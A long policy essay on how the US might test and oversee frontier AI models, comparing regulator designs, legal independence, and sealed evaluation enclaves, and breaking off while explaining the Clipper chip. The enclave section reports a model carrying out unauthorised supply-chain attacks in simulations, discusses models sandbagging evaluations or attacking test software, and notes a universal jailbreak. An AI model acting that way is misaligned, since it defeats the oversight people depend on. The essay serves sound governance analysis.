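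At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails. Developers would help write them, but the body would eventually need secret tests of its own so that nobody could train a model to pass. Once the process had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough.

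Amodei wanted a government agency, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block releases from the agency's first day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says the two men disagree mainly about whether the government alone should have the final say.

Hassabis runs a company whose models the body would test. His proposal leaves out many details an outsider would need to judge it, including who would hold the weights during testing, who would see the results, and how a developer could appeal. The body would also test models together with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, so the government would be involved from the start.

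### A plan that stalled in the White House

The administration also had reasons to want a steadier arrangement than the June letter to Anthropic. It had since pressed OpenAI into making significant changes before releasing a model called Sol, and both companies called its demands excessive. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and the president had not yet seen it. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis called the administration's signals "very positive" and hoped to have the body running by the end of the year.

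Officials circulated a draft executive order that summer, but it went no further, according to the headline of The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026) reported that by mid-September the president was publicly playing down the need for any guardrails. He posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In late September and October, the White House then gave the intelligence agencies a larger role.

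### Who pays, and who lets the testers in

The most useful critique of the idea is *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. The Council on Foreign Relations published it nine days after Hassabis's essay. Vinh Nguyen used to be the NSA's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST. All three like the idea of a FINRA-style body but think its success depends on details that nobody had settled.

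If developers pay for the testing body, it may go easy on them, as the credit-rating agencies went easy on the banks. Giving public members a majority on the board helps, but their interests can shift over time until they no longer represent the public. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore split the work into three parts with separate funding. AI companies would not fund the work of defining what "safe" means, but the industry would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations. For example, RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, could be paired with a civil-liberties group like the Center for Democracy & Technology.

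They don't name a source for the neutral funding. Congress is the obvious one, but a body that depends on a yearly vote is easy to underfund. Thomas suggests a levy on companies that sell computing power, with minimum and maximum rates set by law. That would spread the cost across everyone who uses AI and reduce any one developer's influence over the budget. Google would still have some influence, since it both sells computing power and builds frontier models.

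The other detail is access, which companies now give outside testers when they choose to, under a nondisclosure agreement, one release at a time. Companies are sometimes generous. Gadinis (2026) mentions in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that METR, an independent evaluator, had a month in the spring with unreleased models at four companies. But a company that disliked the results could decline the next time. Nguyen and colleagues would have companies commit to several years of funding and access in one agreement, including access to models used only internally, so that a company could not quietly withdraw funding or access. This is an improvement, although a company can break a contract and pay damages. A law that made access a condition of selling the model would be harder to escape.

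### When a test result is a national security asset

A FINRA inspection might reveal that a broker has cheated its clients, which would be of little value to a spy. A test of a frontier model could produce a working attack on software that half the world's banks use. Nguyen and colleagues observe that FINRA has never had to handle anything similar. A body with early access to every leading model would also become one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage.

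They warn that if the intelligence agencies get too close, the body becomes their subsidiary, without the legal controls that apply to the agencies. But if it keeps the agencies too far away, dangerous capabilities may go unexamined until an adversary finds them.

Their remedy has two parts. A small group with security clearances, located inside the intelligence community, would pass on what the government knows about real threats so that the testers could design better tests. The government would not write the tests. The body would also sort its results into three tiers from the day it opened:

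- Unclassified ratings, which anyone can read.
- Confidential findings, which go to the developer.
- Classified details of what the model can do.

They want the tiers in place early because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits.

Suppose the testers find that a new model can break into a file-transfer program that many banks use. The public sees that the model is rated in the highest class for hacking. The developer learns which prompts produced the attack and can train the model to refuse them. The attack itself goes into the classified tier, where it can presumably be read by the cleared group, which works for the agencies with the most use for it. None of the three lists of recipients includes the company that makes the file-transfer program.

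So the scheme does not block the second route to capture, in which an overseer keeps the findings of tests. It reduces the risk somewhat, since fewer people would see the attack and the public would at least learn from the rating that the model had dangerous skills. But the classified tier could also make matters worse, because testers who might otherwise phone the manufacturer might need permission to do so.

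Fairly small changes would fix much of this. The body could employ the cleared group itself and get threat information from the agencies, so the details wouldn't have to leave the body. Its charter could require it to tell a software maker about a flaw within a few days, and no later than it told any agency. An agency that wanted a delay would have to ask in writing, and the body would publish the number of requests each year.

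A private body might already have some protection against having its findings classified. Under the executive order that governs secrecy, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. (Nuclear weapons designs are an exception.) A private organisation that ran its own tests on its own computers with industry money could argue that the government couldn't classify its findings. Hassabis's plan would weaken that argument, because a finding from a National Laboratory belongs to the government.

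### What makes a public body independent

The alternative to a private body is a public one that Congress creates by statute and protects from interference. This protection traditionally has four parts.

- Fixed terms, usually longer than a president's and staggered, so that no president can fill every seat at once.
- Removal only for cause, such as neglect of duty or misconduct, so that a member can vote against the president and keep the job.
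- A budget that doesn't depend on the people whom the body checks. The Federal Reserve, for example, pays its costs from its own income.
- The power to publish without asking anyone's permission.

CAISI had none of these, and the administration could reportedly order it not to publish its findings. The rules for the NSA-led review that has overtaken it were still secret on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

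For ninety years, the other three depended on removal protection, which rested on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal without cause. The Court overruled it by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without claiming any of the causes in the statute. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains the Court's reasoning that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president, who can dismiss them at will. The Court considered the FTC's powers to issue binding rules, judge cases and sue companies to be executive.

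The ruling covers only the FTC, but dozens of commissions have similar clauses, and most of these probably no longer offer any protection. A new AI commission that could license models or order them offline would have no better claim to protection than the FTC had.

The Federal Reserve is the exception. The Court upheld its governors' protection on the same day, citing the bank's "distinct historical tradition". The National Constitution Center calls that ruling narrow and emphasises that the administration had not let the governor it dismissed argue her case. An agency founded in 2027 could not cite a long history to justify the same protection.

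A body that only tested models and published the results might still be allowed to be independent, but nobody can be sure until someone sues. The Court wrote that an agency uses executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties, and a tester with no power to punish or forbid arguably doesn't do that. However, the old exception for expert bodies without much executive power came from *Humphrey's Executor*, and the Court overruled whatever was left of that case.

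### Dismissals and the quorum rule

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is close to being such a body. It examines whether American counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. It can read classified records and publish reports, but it can't stop a programme. Its five members serve staggered six-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. In January 2025 the White House dismissed all three Democrats, leaving one Republican. The board needs three members for a quorum, so it could no longer act as a board.

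Two of the three sued. The statute has no clause on removal, but in May of that year a district judge ruled that the board's purpose implied one and ordered their reinstatement. An appeals court suspended the order weeks later. After *Slaughter*, a claim like theirs would be even harder to win.

The board had fixed terms, members from both parties, access to secrets and a duty to publish, yet one round of dismissals made it useless. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority before an agency acts, so that a president's allies could not act alone. These rules work well against an agency that might abuse its power, but they backfire with a watchdog because a president can stop it from acting by emptying its seats.

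If an AI commission had five members, three of them from the president's party, and needed four votes to issue a stop order, the president's allies could not shut down a critic's model without support from the other side. But if the president dismissed the other two members, the commission could not stop any model, however dangerous. The law would have to settle what happens when the commission has too few members to issue a stop order. It could let the professional staff keep testing and publishing, and let a court issue stop orders at the staff's request until the seats were filled, although the *Slaughter* majority might object to that too.

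Congress could also keep the testers out of the executive branch by placing them in the Government Accountability Office. Only Congress can remove the head of that office, who serves a 15-year term. But in 1986 the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so a tester there could report on a model but not block it.

### Can a private board stay out of the president's reach?

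Thomas instead concludes from *Slaughter* that independence has to come from the private board, because the president now controls every possible supervising agency but can't dismiss the board's members. He would give members staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups, so neither could pack the board.

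But a private body can't have the final say. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, courts do not allow Congress to hand government power to private parties without real supervision. When FINRA tried to expel a brokerage called Alpine through a fast-track procedure, the federal appeals court in Washington found that this was probably unlawful because the expulsion would take effect before the SEC could review it, according to the law firm Stradley Ronon. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's broader challenge in 2025. That left FINRA's structure intact, but the SEC must have a chance to review an expulsion before it takes effect, according to Carlton Fields, another law firm.

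A private AI body that ordered a model offline the same afternoon would invite a similar challenge. The body might win, because blocking one product is less drastic than closing a firm, but a careful designer would give the power to order emergency stops to the supervisor, which works for the president. Under Thomas's plan, the supervisor would approve the body's rules and budget, could veto new board members, and could write rules itself if the body failed to. He would limit this power by requiring the supervisor to give reasons, restricting the subjects on which it can edit rules, and letting courts settle disputes. A determined president could still do a lot of damage by having the supervisor reject the budget and every nominee.

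A body can also lose its private status if the government is too closely involved. Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after the Enron scandal as a non-profit corporation outside the government. But the SEC chose its members, and in 2010 the Supreme Court treated them as government officers and struck down some of their protection from removal. If the supervisor appointed the members of an AI body, courts would probably treat them the same way. Thomas's nominating process avoids this, except perhaps for the first board, which Congress or a selection committee would have to choose.

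Gadinis would give the private body less to do. He thinks any federal AI regulator would end up under White House control, and he prefers the model of the international accounting standards board. That board began in 1973 as a group of professional bodies. In 2001 it became independent of the industry that paid for it. Its members now work full-time, give up their ties to firms and draw salaries from a foundation. Public regulators can veto who sits on the board but have no power over the standards, which more than 140 jurisdictions require companies to follow. An AI version would write the safety standard, and outside auditors would check whether each developer met it.

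The people who write a standard never need to hold a dangerous model, so they have little to misuse. But companies follow accounting standards because governments require them to, and an AI standard would need the same backing. Auditors could report that a developer had broken the standard, but someone else would have to stop the model.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States put its nuclear programme under civilian control in 1947, when the Atomic Energy Commission, run by five civilians, took it over from the army. The commission owned the country's bomb material, built the weapons and at first kept custody of them. In 1948 President Truman refused to hand them to the armed forces. But custody shifted as the arsenal grew and commanders wanted weapons close at hand, and by the end of the 1950s the military held most of them.

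In 1954 Congress also told the commission to promote civilian nuclear power and license the reactors. Critics complained for years that it went easy on an industry it was trying to build. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. Licensing went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while weapons and research went to an agency that soon became part of the Energy Department.

The split dealt with industry capture. It did much less about the state's own use of the technology, because the new regulator had no authority over the bomb factories and the people who ran them kept judging their safety. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made bomb cores, over environmental crimes, and the contractor later pleaded guilty.

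The main lesson for AI is that civilian control of an agency does little to predict how it will use a capability. An agency that builds or uses the strongest models should not also judge whether they are safe, and an outside judge needs authority over the government's models as well as the companies'. The National Laboratories in Hassabis's plan include direct heirs of the commission, such as Los Alamos and Livermore, which still design nuclear weapons. They are very well suited to testing whether a model contains too much information about nuclear weapons, but less suited to being neutral custodians of the rest of its knowledge.

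### British judges who approve hacking warrants

Another approach is to let the state have the capability but control each use. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister who signs a warrant for intercepting messages or hacking into devices usually needs a Judicial Commissioner to approve it before it takes effect. The commissioners, who are current or former senior judges, check whether the intrusion is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency a warrant can take effect at once, but a commissioner must review it within three working days and can end it. If a commissioner refuses a warrant, the minister can appeal to the chief commissioner, whose decision is final. The prime minister appoints the commissioners for three-year terms and, apart from cases such as a criminal conviction, can't remove one without a vote in both houses of Parliament.

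This is a strong check on the first route to capture. An intelligence agency with a powerful hacking model would need a judge's approval before using it on many kinds of target. The check would also transfer well to the United States, where federal judges serve for life and *Slaughter* doesn't affect them. A US court already approves some surveillance inside the country, though no American judge approves the hacking of a foreign ministry.

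The check is limited because a judge sees mostly what the agency chooses to present. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in applications to the US surveillance court for permission to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. Warrants also leave the agency with its copy of the model and its list of flaws, so a later government could use both as soon as it repealed the law.

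### Brussels and London

The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to being a working regulator of frontier models that isn't backed by an intelligence agency. Since August 2026, under the EU's AI Act, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models, restrict or recall a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's courts can review its decisions.

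The Office is not independent in the traditional sense, because it is a department of the Commission. The Commission also promotes European AI and negotiates trade with Washington, so political bargaining could influence whom the Office investigates. The Office has little use for a hacking model, however, because member states are responsible for national security. Its findings could still reach national governments that run intelligence services, although the act requires confidentiality. The act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so a French or German agency could use a frontier model for spying without coming under the Office's rules.

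The Office's main weakness on the release test is timing. The act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, and most of its duties begin when the model reaches the European market. A recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. The Office also can't keep a model off the market in California.

By contrast, Britain's AI Security Institute has probably the strongest technical staff of any public tester, and companies let it see models before release. Gadinis notes that it found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and published the result. But it is part of a government ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute protects its staff or reports, and it can't demand access to a model or block its release. A minister could redirect it at any time, so its good record of publishing depends on ministers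 wanting it to publish. It also works closely with the intelligence agencies, which got Mythos through it.

### Scoring the designs

| Design | Release test | Capture test |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body while joining is voluntary | Weak. A reckless developer can stay out. | Fair. It has little power to abuse, but government laboratories share in the testing. |
| Hassabis's body once a pass is compulsory | Good for releases in the US. It doesn't clearly cover internal use. | Uncertain. The president controls the supervisor, and nothing settles who keeps the findings. |
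| A federal commission with stop power | Potentially the best, if Congress funds it well. | Poor since *Slaughter*, unless courts can review its orders quickly. |
| The Atomic Energy Commission | Good against private misuse of bomb material, weaker on reactors. | Poor. It made the weapons that it controlled. |
| Judicial approval of each use | None. It does not apply to developers. | Good against using the model, with little effect on the other three routes. |
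| The EU's AI Office | Fair. It has real powers, but mostly after release. | Fairly good. It has no spy service, though politics could influence its decisions. |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Weak. It can only advise. | Mixed. It publishes, but at ministers' discretion, and spy agencies get access through it. |

American law now makes it hard for one body to do well in both columns. The power to stop a model has to stay with a government official the president can dismiss, and a body independent of the president can do little more than test and publish. Congress could still divide the work. A private board along Thomas's lines would test every model and publish a rating, a federal official would decide whether to stop it, and a judge would review the order within days. An official who shut down a critic's harmless model would then have to explain the clean test result in court. If the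 official ignored a dangerous model, they would have to explain the bad rating to the public, which is a weaker check because nobody could make them act.

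## Testing a model inside a sealed computing environment

Even a well-designed testing board would learn what unreleased models can do, and the board or an agency could misuse that knowledge. An evaluation enclave reduces this risk by limiting what the testers can learn. The developer puts a model into a sealed computing environment, the evaluator puts in the test questions, and only the results that both agreed beforehand to release come out.

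The idea comes from structured transparency, a framework that Andrew Trask, founder of the non-profit OpenMined, and eight co-authors set out in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). They credit co-author Eric Drexler with the name. Organisations often share either a whole file or nothing, even when the other side needs only one fact from it. By contrast, a guard with a sniffer dog learns whether a suitcase contains explosives and nothing else about its contents. Under the framework, the people designing an exchange of information decide who can see the inputs, who can see the outputs, how each side can check that both are genuine, and who sets the rules.

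AI testing normally forces one side to take a risk. If an evaluator sends its questions to the developer's servers, the developer can see them, and they may end up in the next model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. If the developer hands over the weights instead, the evaluator can copy the model or use it for something else.

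### A biological weapons test, step by step

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and a public institute wants to know how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. The institute has 400 questions, which it keeps secret for much the same reasons that the NSA has for hiding its hacking benchmark. A test along the lines that Trask, Messing and colleagues describe would go like this:

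1. Both sides write and approve a test program, practising on a toy model and invented questions. The program puts each question to the model, marks the answer against a key and adds up the score.
2. One side rents a computer with a suitable processor from a cloud company. When the enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the computer's memory with it. The side that rents the machine can switch it off but has no other special powers.
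3. The processor takes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it, using a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed report is the attestation. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and checks that the hash matches the program it approved. The report must also contain a random number that the side has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
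4. The developer sends the weights, and the institute sends the questions and the marking key, over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
5. The program runs the test.
6. The enclave releases the score, with a signed record of the model, test and software that produced it.
7. The enclave shuts down and destroys the temporary key, which makes anything left in memory unreadable.

If everything works, each party learns very little:

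| Stage | The developer learns | The institute learns | The cloud company learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the program | How the marking works | How to send the model a question | Nothing |
| Checking the attestation | That the approved software is running | That the approved software is running | Who rented the machine |
| Loading the secrets | Nothing | Nothing | Roughly how large the files are |
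| Running the test | Nothing | Nothing | How long the test takes |
| Releasing the score | The score, but not the questions | The score, but not the answers | Nothing |

A score from 0 to 400 has 401 possible values, so it can still convey at most log₂ 401 ≈ 8.6 bits of information, about as much as nine yes-or-no answers. Someone who slipped hostile code into the program would need more than 900 runs to smuggle out a one-kilobyte attack (8,000 bits) through the score, and a terabyte of weights would take far too many runs to be practical. But a developer that could repeat the test after every small change to its model might gradually work out what the questions cover. The two sides therefore have to agree on the number of runs as well as the form of the result.

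The developer may also want to hide some of the code that runs the model, which makes it harder for the institute to approve the program. Trask, Messing and colleagues would let either side hide parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as basic arithmetic, that cannot send data out of the enclave.

### Trials with stand-ins and with real secrets

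OpenMined ran a small pilot in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes it as the first practical test of the Nvidia H100's enclave across two organisations. The H100 is a graphics chip widely used for AI. The pilot used only public material. GPT-2, an old model anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions.

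The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing and approving the test. So the pilot is evidence that two organisations can agree on a computation without showing each other the inputs, but it provides little evidence of how well the protection would withstand an attacker.

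Four Cambridge researchers built a more complete system the following year, described in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025). They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. The enclave had no graphics chip and limited memory, so they had to compress the model by storing each weight in four bits.

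In the enclave, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. The enclave itself probably reduced accuracy only slightly, because the compressed model scored 52.6% on a similar machine without one. Speed was a much bigger problem. Output was 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second in the enclave and 202 on the graphics chip. At the enclave's rate, a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before answering would need an hour and a half for each question.

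Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and 12 cents on the graphics chip, a ratio of about 48. The same work cost $2.61 on an ordinary processor without an enclave, which is 21.7 times the graphics chip's cost and matches the paper's headline ratio. Doing without a graphics chip therefore raised the cost about 22 times, and the enclave roughly doubled it again. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with suitable graphics chips to reduce the total overhead to perhaps five times. Trask, Messing and colleagues put the computing overhead of such chips below 5%, a figure that comes from Nvidia.

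On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial with real secrets on both sides. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) present it mainly as a way to keep test questions out of training data, though they also expect it to be useful for cybersecurity tests and government evaluators. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on one H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, the auditing institute, tested it with prompts on weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts on harmful content.

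According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. However, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them themselves. This is sensible for a test of harmful content, but it reveals more to the evaluator than releasing only a score would.

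The protection also had gaps, which Trask, Messing and colleagues admit. Google could not rewrite the software that runs Gemini entirely in open components, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside could inspect. Outsiders also can't rebuild the operating system exactly from its published source. AVERI still had to trust Google quite a lot, because Google ran the cloud, owned the model and verified the attestation through its own service. This weakens the usual argument for enclaves, which is that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to conspire to break them.

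Large models are also hard to fit in these environments. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with one terabyte of weights would need at least 13 of them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, concludes that current systems are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Trask, Messing and colleagues next plan to spread the work over many connected chips. As in 2024, they found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

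Other fields with the same problem are adopting the method. Hospitals can now use it to test medical AI on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*. In the United States, NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations to inform voluntary standards.

### Published code and logs

An attestation proves that a computer loaded software with a particular hash, but a hash is useless to someone who does not know what the software does. An outsider needs the source code and a way to build exactly the same program from it, so they can compare the hashes. If anyone can do this, a single honest expert who gets a different hash can expose a swapped program.

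Some companies already publish part of what is needed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) mentions a Microsoft service whose public policy lists the approved versions of the model, its standing instructions and the software that runs it. The paper proposes the same method for AI systems that assess public grant applications.

Published code can still contain mistakes. The security firm Trail of Bits examined the enclaves that Meta built to summarise WhatsApp messages privately and found 28 issues, eight of them serious. In one case, the system loaded some of its settings after taking the hash, so a malicious insider could have changed what the software did without invalidating the attestation. Meta fully fixed 16 issues before launch, including the serious ones that the firm describes, and partly fixed four. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about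 TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that the basic approach is sound but that other systems probably have similar flaws. An audit may also miss some flaws. The security firm NCC Group (2025) noted several limits on the scope of its review of a comparable Google system.

A log can record every run. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so if anyone alters or deletes an old entry, the hashes no longer match. Schnabl and colleagues publish the attested result of each audit in such a log, with hashes of the model and the test. If a developer ran a test five times and announced only the best score, the other four scores would still be in the log.

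Logging inside an enclave could also help oversee the NSA, where the people who review the records answer to the director. A developer could supply its model's weights encrypted and release the key only to an enclave running approved software, which would record each use before answering. If an official removed the recording step, the software's hash would change and the developer would not release the key. Gloria Z (2026) suggests in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that outsiders could use attestations from enclaves to verify that a government isn't misusing AI for surveillance.

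An attestation covers only one enclave, and Gloria Z points out that the same machine could run a second, unmonitored one. The log would therefore be complete only if the agency had no other copy of the weights. A second problem is that the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 directs agencies to make sure that no supplier can block a system the armed forces depend on, and a developer that held the key could do so. An agency might more readily accept dividing the key among several parties.

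### What a fixed test misses

Experts often don't know what to ask until they have seen how a model behaves. A tester notices a strange answer, follows it up, and finds a way past the safeguards that nobody had thought of. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact with government testers during critical phases and frequent detailed technical discussions, and nobody could have written all of that into a program beforehand.

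Some tests also require more than questioning the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access. At the lowest, an evaluator can only send requests and read the replies, and has minimal information about the model. At the highest, the evaluator can examine the model's internal workings and gets comprehensive information from the developer. Enclaves are promising for tests that examine a model's internals, because an approved program could inspect the weights without giving the evaluator a copy. However, the evaluator would still have to decide in advance what to look for.

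One compromise is to put a second AI model in the enclave to do the probing. It could spend days following up on strange answers, then release only a grade and the type of weakness it found. The researchers at the AViD workshop suggested confidential analysis by AI as a subject for future work. However, everyone would have to trust the second model, which might miss things a human expert would catch.

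Hacking tests are harder to seal because the model runs programs and attacks a practice network, which would also have to be inside the enclave. The British institute, UK AISI, reported in September that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. Such a model might also attack the test itself. Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that an enclave would stop at once if a model altered the test software, because the hash would no longer match. That would require repeated checks because, as Gloria Z notes, a hash taken at launch doesn't guarantee that the software stays the same afterwards.

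Finally, a model may deliberately do badly on the test. Schnabl and colleagues mention research on models that underperform during evaluations. An enclave can prove that a model answered 400 questions, but not that it tried to answer them correctly. Keeping the questions secret stops the developer from training the model to fail them, but the model could still recognise that it was taking a test about weapons.

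### Who makes the chips and where they stand

The whole system depends on the company that makes the processor. According to Gloria Z, anyone who controls the manufacturer's certification keys could in principle sign a report for software that never ran, without having the chip. Independent experts can't fully check the design or the factory. These trials mostly used chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, which are all American companies, so an American agency that wanted to get around an enclave could try pressuring them.

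Physical access is a more immediate weakness. Designers built these protections mostly to stop remote attackers and dishonest system administrators. Researchers with access to the hardware have broken such protections on several types of chip. Guards, cameras and enclosures that reveal tampering help, but they offer little protection against an attacker who employs the guards.

So the location of the machines matters as much as the choice of chip. Each possible host has a different reason to cheat. A developer already has the weights, but if it broke into the enclave, it could read the test questions and possibly forge a good score. An intelligence agency already has the questions, or could ask for them, but it might want the weights. Theft of the weights would be much worse than a leak of the questions, which an institute can replace, because the developer can't recall a stolen model. If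 those were the only two possible hosts, the machines should be at the developer's site, with the evaluator's seals and cameras on them.

A third party's building would be better. The owner should have no use for a hacking model and no stake in the score, and both sides should be able to inspect the machines and switch them off. A university computing centre might qualify if it had good security and didn't depend on either side for most of its money. Repeating a test on another manufacturer's chips would make the result harder to forge, but Schnabl and colleagues warn that it also gives thieves another chance to steal the weights, since breaking one enclave is enough.

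Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace some of this trust. They let someone prove that a secret model produced a certain answer without revealing the model, and they are valid no matter who made the chip. Producing a proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, though the AViD summary describes rapid progress over the past two years. The proof doesn't hide the questions from whoever runs the model, so it would not replace an enclave entirely.

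### Sealed testing on the two tests

An enclave alone does poorly on the release test because it doesn't give anyone the right to examine a model or the power to stop one. Anthropic declined in September to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Better equipment would not have changed the institute's legal position.

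Enclaves could still make it easier to pass a law requiring tests, because developers could no longer object that testing would expose their weights. They could also prevent a developer from submitting a cautious version of its model for testing and then releasing another. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the released model also runs in an enclave, and users receive a signed record showing that it is the model that earned the published score. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype of a similar system, which would link each output to a particular set of weights. These safeguards against swapping models don't work for open-weight models.

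On the capture test, the results vary by route.

A sealed environment makes the model's weights much harder to take, because the tester never receives a copy and the cloud company never receives a readable one. It also protects against secret legal demands. *Move fast, make shit*, a blog post on confidential computing, describes the technology as a way to make trusted hosts unable to comply with "blind subpoenas". A government would have to go to the developer, which would know about the demand and could fight it in court. These protections assume that the government doesn't have the machines in its own building.

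Using the model is just as hard if the evaluator receives only a score. But this protection disappears if the evaluator receives the full answers, as AVERI did, and the arrangement can then be worse than ordinary access. With ordinary access, the developer can usually see what a tester asks and can close the account. In a double-blind test, the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers, so a spy agency could include a request for an attack on a real target among its test questions without the developer knowing. For hacking models, full answers should therefore go only to an evaluator with no link to an intelligence service.

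A sealed environment does little to prevent an official from rationing access, since the official can still make one company wait longer than another. But an attested score makes it harder to invent a bad result for a critic's model, and if the hash of the test is public, the official can't secretly give the critic a harder test than everyone else.

If a test outputs only a score, the agency can't hoard the flaws the model discovers, but the manufacturers of the affected products don't learn about them. If the model discovers a flaw in a hospital's router, for example, the enclave destroys the details when it shuts down, and the next attacker with a similar model may find the same flaw. The two sides could solve this by agreeing on a second output, a description of the flaw encrypted so that only the router's manufacturer can read it. The manufacturer would then be the first to know about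 the flaw, and the testers would learn only that they had sent a warning. The program would have to work out reliably whose software was at fault, which is easiest when the test uses a fixed list of products.

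## The Clipper chip: decryption keys split between two government agencies

The idea of splitting a key between two holders, so that neither can use it alone, is older than the enclave. The US government tried it in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let investigators with legal authority listen in. Its designers faced a problem similar to that of AI oversight. They wanted the state to have an intrusive power and the public to believe that no single office could use it.

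Encryption scrambles a message using a secret number called a key, so an eavesdropper without the key hears only noise. By the early 1990s encryption was getting cheap, and officials feared losing the wiretaps that Congress had authorised in 1968. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which cites Senate testimony by NIST's deputy director, Raymond Kammer, officials saw three options. They could do nothing, promote weak encryption that would leave honest users exposed, or promote strong encryption and keep a spare key. They chose the third, known as key escrow.

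The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced a voluntary programme on 16 April and said that "two independent entities" would hold the keys, but did not name them. Ten months later, the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) named them as NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division.

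### How investigators would unlock a call

Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent 80-bit key, the unit key. For every call, the two phones agreed on a new session key to encrypt the conversation. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) required the chip to send a "law enforcement access field" with each call. This field contained the serial number, a short code for detecting tampering, and the session key encrypted with the unit key. The chip then encrypted the whole field with a key that was the same in every chip.

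Investigators would unlock a call in five steps:

1. They got legal authority for a wiretap, normally a court order, and found that the call was encrypted.
2. A special decoding computer opened the outer layer of the access field and displayed the chip's serial number.
3. They sent the number to both holders and certified that the wiretap was lawful. A government attorney had to confirm this.
4. Officers from each holder brought its part of the unit key to the listening site on a floppy disk.
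5. The computer combined the parts into the unit key, used that to unlock the session key, and decoded both sides of the conversation.

### Splitting a key with exclusive-or

The split used an operation called exclusive-or, which compares two bits and gives 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. Here it is with a four-bit key:

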